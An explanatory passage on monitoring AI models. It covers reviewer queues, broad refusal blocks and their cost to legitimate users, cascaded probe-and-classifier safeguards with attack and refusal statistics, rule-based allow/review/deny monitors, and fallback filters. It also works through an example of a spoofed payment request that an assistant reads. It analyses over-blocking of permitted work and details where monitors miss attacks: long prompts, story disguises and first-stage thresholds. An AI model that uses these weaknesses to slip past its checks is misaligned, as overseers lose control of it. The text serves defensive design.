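A hypothetical calculation shows how fast such a queue builds. Ten operators who need 30 seconds per request can handle 20 requests a minute. They normally receive 8 a minute, so they are idle more than half of the time. If a power cut raises the rate to 60, the backlog grows by 40 requests a minute. After 15 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait half an hour. Hiring five more operators would only cut that wait to 15 minutes.

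Requests from software agents can arrive in bursts, as they do in a power cut, so staffing for the average rate can leave too few reviewers. A change to a classifier, a new kind of attack or a broken data source can make thousands of agents refer cases to the same few people at once. The reviewers can let the queue grow, so that genuine payments miss their deadlines, or they can work faster and check each case less carefully. Even without this pressure, testers in Anthropic's permission study caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

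The designer also has to decide what the system does while a request waits for an answer. Zabolotnii's policy holds a payment while its request is unanswered, which usually does little harm. A car that waits in a junction obstructs other traffic, including other cars in its own fleet, which may then need help too. An escalation rule for machines therefore needs a time limit and a safe place to wait, and the fleet needs a way to reduce new requests before they overwhelm the operators.

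### When a miss cannot be undone

The case for accepting many false blocks is strongest when a miss is irreversible but a block can be undone. Anthropic makes this argument for biology. Fable 5 might give someone developing a biological weapon real help that could not be taken back. A student whose question goes to Opus instead of Fable 5 gets a somewhat worse answer and can ask again when the classifier improves. By the thresholds given earlier, even a very small chance of helping someone develop a weapon can outweigh many worse answers to students.

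A wide margin also protects against attackers who manipulate the classifier. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. A trick that gets a request slightly past the boundary then usually unlocks something within this margin, and the attacker needs a much stronger trick to reach dangerous material. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin larger than in any previous launch.

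Another argument for the broad block is that it let programmers and office workers use Fable 5 sooner. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The block disadvantaged biologists, but they would not have had the model during the delay either. This argument assumes that releasing the model early was worth the remaining risk, which critics of rapid development would dispute.

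A block is useful only if it prevents harm that would otherwise have happened, so a severe worst case does not justify every block. When Anthropic examined Amazon's bypass, it found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic described this as routine defensive work, yet it trained a new classifier to block the technique, which gave programmers more false alarms. The block may have reassured the government, but it cannot have hindered attackers much, because other models could do the same work.

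A block is also not always as reversible as a delayed answer. Cancer researchers can't recover months of lost work. Some medicines come from dangerous substances, and Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A drug developer and a poisoner might send the same request, so no threshold based on the text alone can allow one and block the other. To address this, Anthropic set up a verification programme that gives life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. It had enrolled only its first participants by September, so the block still applied to most professional biologists.

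## Systems that combine refusal and correction

In a doubtful case, a monitor can gather more evidence, refer the case to a person, correct the action or refuse it. Recent systems combine these responses in several ways.

### A cheap check before a costly one

A *cascade* runs a check that needs little compute on every case, then a more demanding check only on the cases that look doubtful. The two stages of Claude Code's auto mode work this way. The least compute-intensive option for the first check is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

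Their system, built at Anthropic, looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While Claude writes an answer, the probe scores the whole exchange, including the user's request. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The system then refuses or continues according to a weighted sum:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

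The scores are log-odds, which have no upper limit. If the probe returns 4 (a 98% chance of harm) and the classifier returns −2 (12%), the final score is 1.3 (about 79%), so a system that refuses above 50% would stop the exchange. Auto mode's rule would let it through because both stages must flag an action. Pooling the scores makes sense here because both checks look for the same hazard and make fairly different errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the pair stopped more attacks than either check alone.

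In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in a shadow deployment, which records decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The system would have refused only about one in 110 escalated exchanges, so the probe can raise many false alarms without blocking many users.

The table compares this system with three earlier ones. An attack counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

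| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

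The reduction in compute in the last row comes mostly from the first stage. In the third system, the small classifier used a third as much compute per input as the larger one and ran on all traffic, while the larger one ran on about 10%. Together they used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger one on everything. With a probe that uses almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the figure drops to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.

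The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is a share of queries, while the 0.38% they compare it with, reported for the original system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), was the increase in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The attack counts are also small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

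A cascade's main weakness is its first threshold, because an exchange that the probe scores too low never reaches the second classifier. If the probe misses 5% of attacks and the second stage misses 10% of the rest, the cascade misses 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. Even a perfect second stage could not bring this below 5%. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could defeat the safeguards, however good the classifiers were.

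### When the probe can decide alone

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, rely more on the probe. Their probe, built at Google DeepMind, checks prompts for requests to help with cyberattacks and has two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify.

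Sending about 8% of cases to Flash produced a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade can also reportedly outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap at most settings, so the ranking is tentative. The error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting suits a service where attacks are rare, but a system can miss many attacks and still have a low error.

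| Test prompts | Probe alone | Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that a model disguised as stories, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Combining the probe and Flash can help because they have different strengths. But if the probe gives a disguised attack a confidently low score, the cascade never sends it to Flash.

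The probe also has to combine evidence from every token in a prompt, so averaging is a problem here too. One probe averaged its scores over the whole prompt and missed 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the harmless text lowered the average. Another relied on the highest-scoring tokens, much like a veto. It missed none of these attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a probe that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Google has used these findings in probes that now run in its public Gemini services, although the researchers warn that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

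### Allow, review or deny

More computing cannot settle a doubt about whether someone approved an action. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a monitor for company agents that sends such cases to a person. It decides in a fixed order:

- If any matching rule forbids the action, the monitor denies it.
- Otherwise, it sends the action to review if a matching rule requires this, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches.
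- It allows everything else.

A learned model scores how trustworthy each piece of evidence is, and the monitor accepts only items that score above a threshold. It never adds the scores together, so if a payment needs an invoice and a confirmation of the account number, ten invoices cannot replace the confirmation.

The researchers generated 60,000 test cases, including forged signatures, outdated documents and actions that no rule covered. The monitor decided 98.9% of the cases correctly and wrongly allowed none. These results are unsurprising because the answer key follows the same principles about evidence and review as the monitor. In a more informative test, the researchers removed six controls one at a time.

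| Control removed | Wrongly allowed, share of all cases | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Required evidence | 28.7% | 57.2% |
| Priority of denials over other rules | 21.2% | 0% |
| Review of unfamiliar actions | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| Human review | 8.9% | 0% |
| Use of the policy version in force at the time | 6.7% | 0% |
| Check for contradictory evidence | 0.1% | 0.7% |

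Without the rule for unfamiliar actions, the monitor wrongly allowed about 7,700 of the 60,000 cases, or 12.8%. Its accuracy also fell by 12.8 percentage points, so removing the rule brought no compensating gain. The table shows that each control stops something the others miss. However, the sizes of these effects depend on how many cases of each type the researchers generated, so they can't show which control would matter most in a real company.

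A monitor that sent every case to review would also never wrongly allow one, so a test needs to count unnecessary reviews too. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues define the *false-review rate* as the share of all cases that the monitor sends to a person when it should have allowed them. They measured it on 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people independently labelled the scenarios and agreed on all of them, marking 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny.

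The monitor allowed none of the 70 cases that it should have stopped, but it sent 30 of the 80 acceptable ones to review. The false-review rate was 20% of all 150 cases, but the more relevant figure for someone with a legitimate request is 37.5%, the share of acceptable cases sent to review. The developers had originally marked the same 30 cases for review, and two general-purpose policy engines with equivalent rules also sent 30 acceptable cases to review. The fault was therefore in the rules, which were stricter than the two reviewers thought necessary.

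Gemma 4 31B, an open language model from Google, made only four errors on these scenarios. It sent to review one case it should have allowed and three it should have denied. It wrongly allowed none of the 70 cases, but its true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 4%. A fixed rule's decisions are easier to audit than the model's because the rule always gives the same answer for the same facts.

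Unnecessary reviews also take up people's time. If a company's assistant proposes 1,000 legitimate payments a day and 37.5% go to review at two minutes each, reviewers spend 12.5 hours a day approving harmless payments. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend tracking false reviews, waiting times and the reasons for escalation to avoid the reflexive approvals and disabled gates described earlier. If the same unfamiliar action keeps reaching reviewers, the company should write a rule for it.

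### Correcting only while a backup is available

A moving vehicle can't wait for a reviewer, so its monitor needs a correction that engineers can trust. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that passes a command only if it can find a safe way to continue afterwards.

This switching filter predicts where the requested command would take the vehicle, then simulates hundreds of random sequences of further commands from there. If at least one sequence avoids every obstacle and ends in a state that the vehicle can safely maintain, such as a standstill, the filter passes the command and stores the safest sequence as a backup. If every sequence fails, the filter switches to the next step of the backup it stored earlier instead of projecting the requested command onto a safe one.

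The guarantee requires an accurate model of the vehicle's motion and enough look-ahead for the vehicle to brake. In one test, the robot could stop from top speed in one second, and the filter looked two seconds ahead. The filter must also find a backup before the vehicle first moves. Until then, it has no trusted correction to apply, so the system should refuse to start.

Checking more sequences makes the filter less likely to intervene needlessly. To limit the share of safe sequences it could have overlooked to ε, with confidence 1 − β, the filter needs at least

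N = (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

samples. With ε = 10% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this is 757. If all 757 fail, then almost certainly no more than 10% of the sequences that the filter might draw are safe. A safe route may still exist in a direction the filter rarely tries. In one test, a filter that concentrated its samples on a single route left the robot stuck among obstacles, while one that spread them over several routes got it to its destination. The stuck robot was safe, but it never finished its task.

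Park and colleagues also simulated a road junction without traffic lights, using 100 test cases for each number of vehicles.

| Vehicles | Cases with a collision, no filter | Cases with a collision, filter | Cases where the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 |

If the filter intervened in every case that would have ended in a collision, the number of needless corrections rose from 4 to 9 to 23 as the junction got busier.

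Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, extend this approach to language-model agents. One of their examples is a shopping assistant that must keep the user's bank balance above her monthly living costs. The safety margin ℓ is the balance minus those costs, and the monitor estimates

V = max over strategies (min over time ℓ).

V is the lowest the margin will fall if the agent does its best to protect it from now on. If V is negative, the agent can no longer avoid breaking the limit.

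Suppose a user has $2,900, must keep $2,000 for living costs and has a $700 bill due tomorrow. If the user's AI assistant makes a $300 purchase, the balance will be $2,600 today but only $1,900 after the bill. A monitor that checks only today's balance would allow the purchase, while one that accounts for the bill could reduce it to $200 or less. If the bill were $1,000, the balance would fall below $2,000 even without a purchase, so correcting or refusing the purchase would not be enough and the assistant would have to warn the user.

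Pandya and colleagues trained monitors and recovery strategies on simulated driving and shopping. They report that these preserved safety and task performance better than systems that only block. But the monitors learn an approximation of V from simulated outcomes, so they don't provide the guarantee that an exact calculation would.

### Defaults that depend on risk

A system also needs a rule for what happens when its monitor doesn't respond in time. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes an architecture in which this rule depends on the action's risk. High-risk actions include irreversible operations, uses of privileged tools and physical actions with large effects. If the safety check times out on one of these, the system blocks the action and opens a priority case for audit. A lower-risk action may go ahead, but the system must log it and escalate it for review.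 If timeouts continue, a circuit breaker switches the whole system to a reduced mode so that one slow component doesn't stall the rest.

The proposal also distinguishes two reasons to doubt a score the check returns. The score may be uncertain, or the organisation may not have audited enough cases of that type. Tracking audit coverage can catch some confident errors, because the system can escalate a case with a confident score if nobody has verified how reliable such scores are. The system can allow, block or escalate an action, or return it to the agent for revision. Too many rounds of blocking and revising trigger an audit.

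The system is so far only a prototype. In one demonstration, it judged 15 constructed patient-portal messages. It initially escalated nine, but after two updates to its safety rules it escalated none, allowing nine of the 15 and blocking six. The final test used the same messages as the first. Malomgré and Simoens present the demonstration as a test of the architecture, not as evidence that it is safe in production. The demonstration doesn't show how the timeout rules would work in a real outage.

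Risk tiers fail when a system assigns a dangerous action to a low tier. For example, auto mode let unauthorised file edits skip its classifier. The tier therefore has to depend on what an action does. Logging offers little protection if nobody reads the log or if the action can't be undone.

### An email and a payment

Suppose the payments assistant reads a message that appears to come from the plumber and gives a new account number for his $1,400 invoice. The assistant then proposes emailing the plumber about Thursday's visit and sending a payment to the new account. The proposed email includes the user's bank account number and the garden gate code.

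For the email, a first check that uses little compute can look for long strings of digits and pass the text to a classifier that uses more. The classifier recognises the bank account number as personal information that the plumber doesn't need. The monitor deletes the number, checks the edited email, sends it and notifies the user of the change. This correction is sound because a program can confirm that the number is gone and the email still serves its purpose.

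The gate code is also private, but the plumber can't get in without it. Deleting it would make the email safer but useless, so the user should decide. Some personal details are hard to delete because the reader can infer them from the rest of the email. Removing the word "diabetes" from an email about insulin deliveries doesn't hide the condition, even though a classifier that looks for the word would pass the new version.

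No small change makes the payment safe. If the message came from a thief, a smaller payment would still send him money. The plumber may really have closed his old account, and the user hasn't approved a payment to that account either. A cascade could examine the message more closely, but it might find nothing suspicious in a well-written fake. The three-way rule handles this better because it requires confirmation of a new account number. There is no confirmation here, so the payment goes to the user for review.

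If the checks time out, the assistant can still look up Thursday's appointment and log the lookup. The email and the payment should wait, because the user can't take back either. She can settle the doubt about the payment by calling the plumber on a number she already had.
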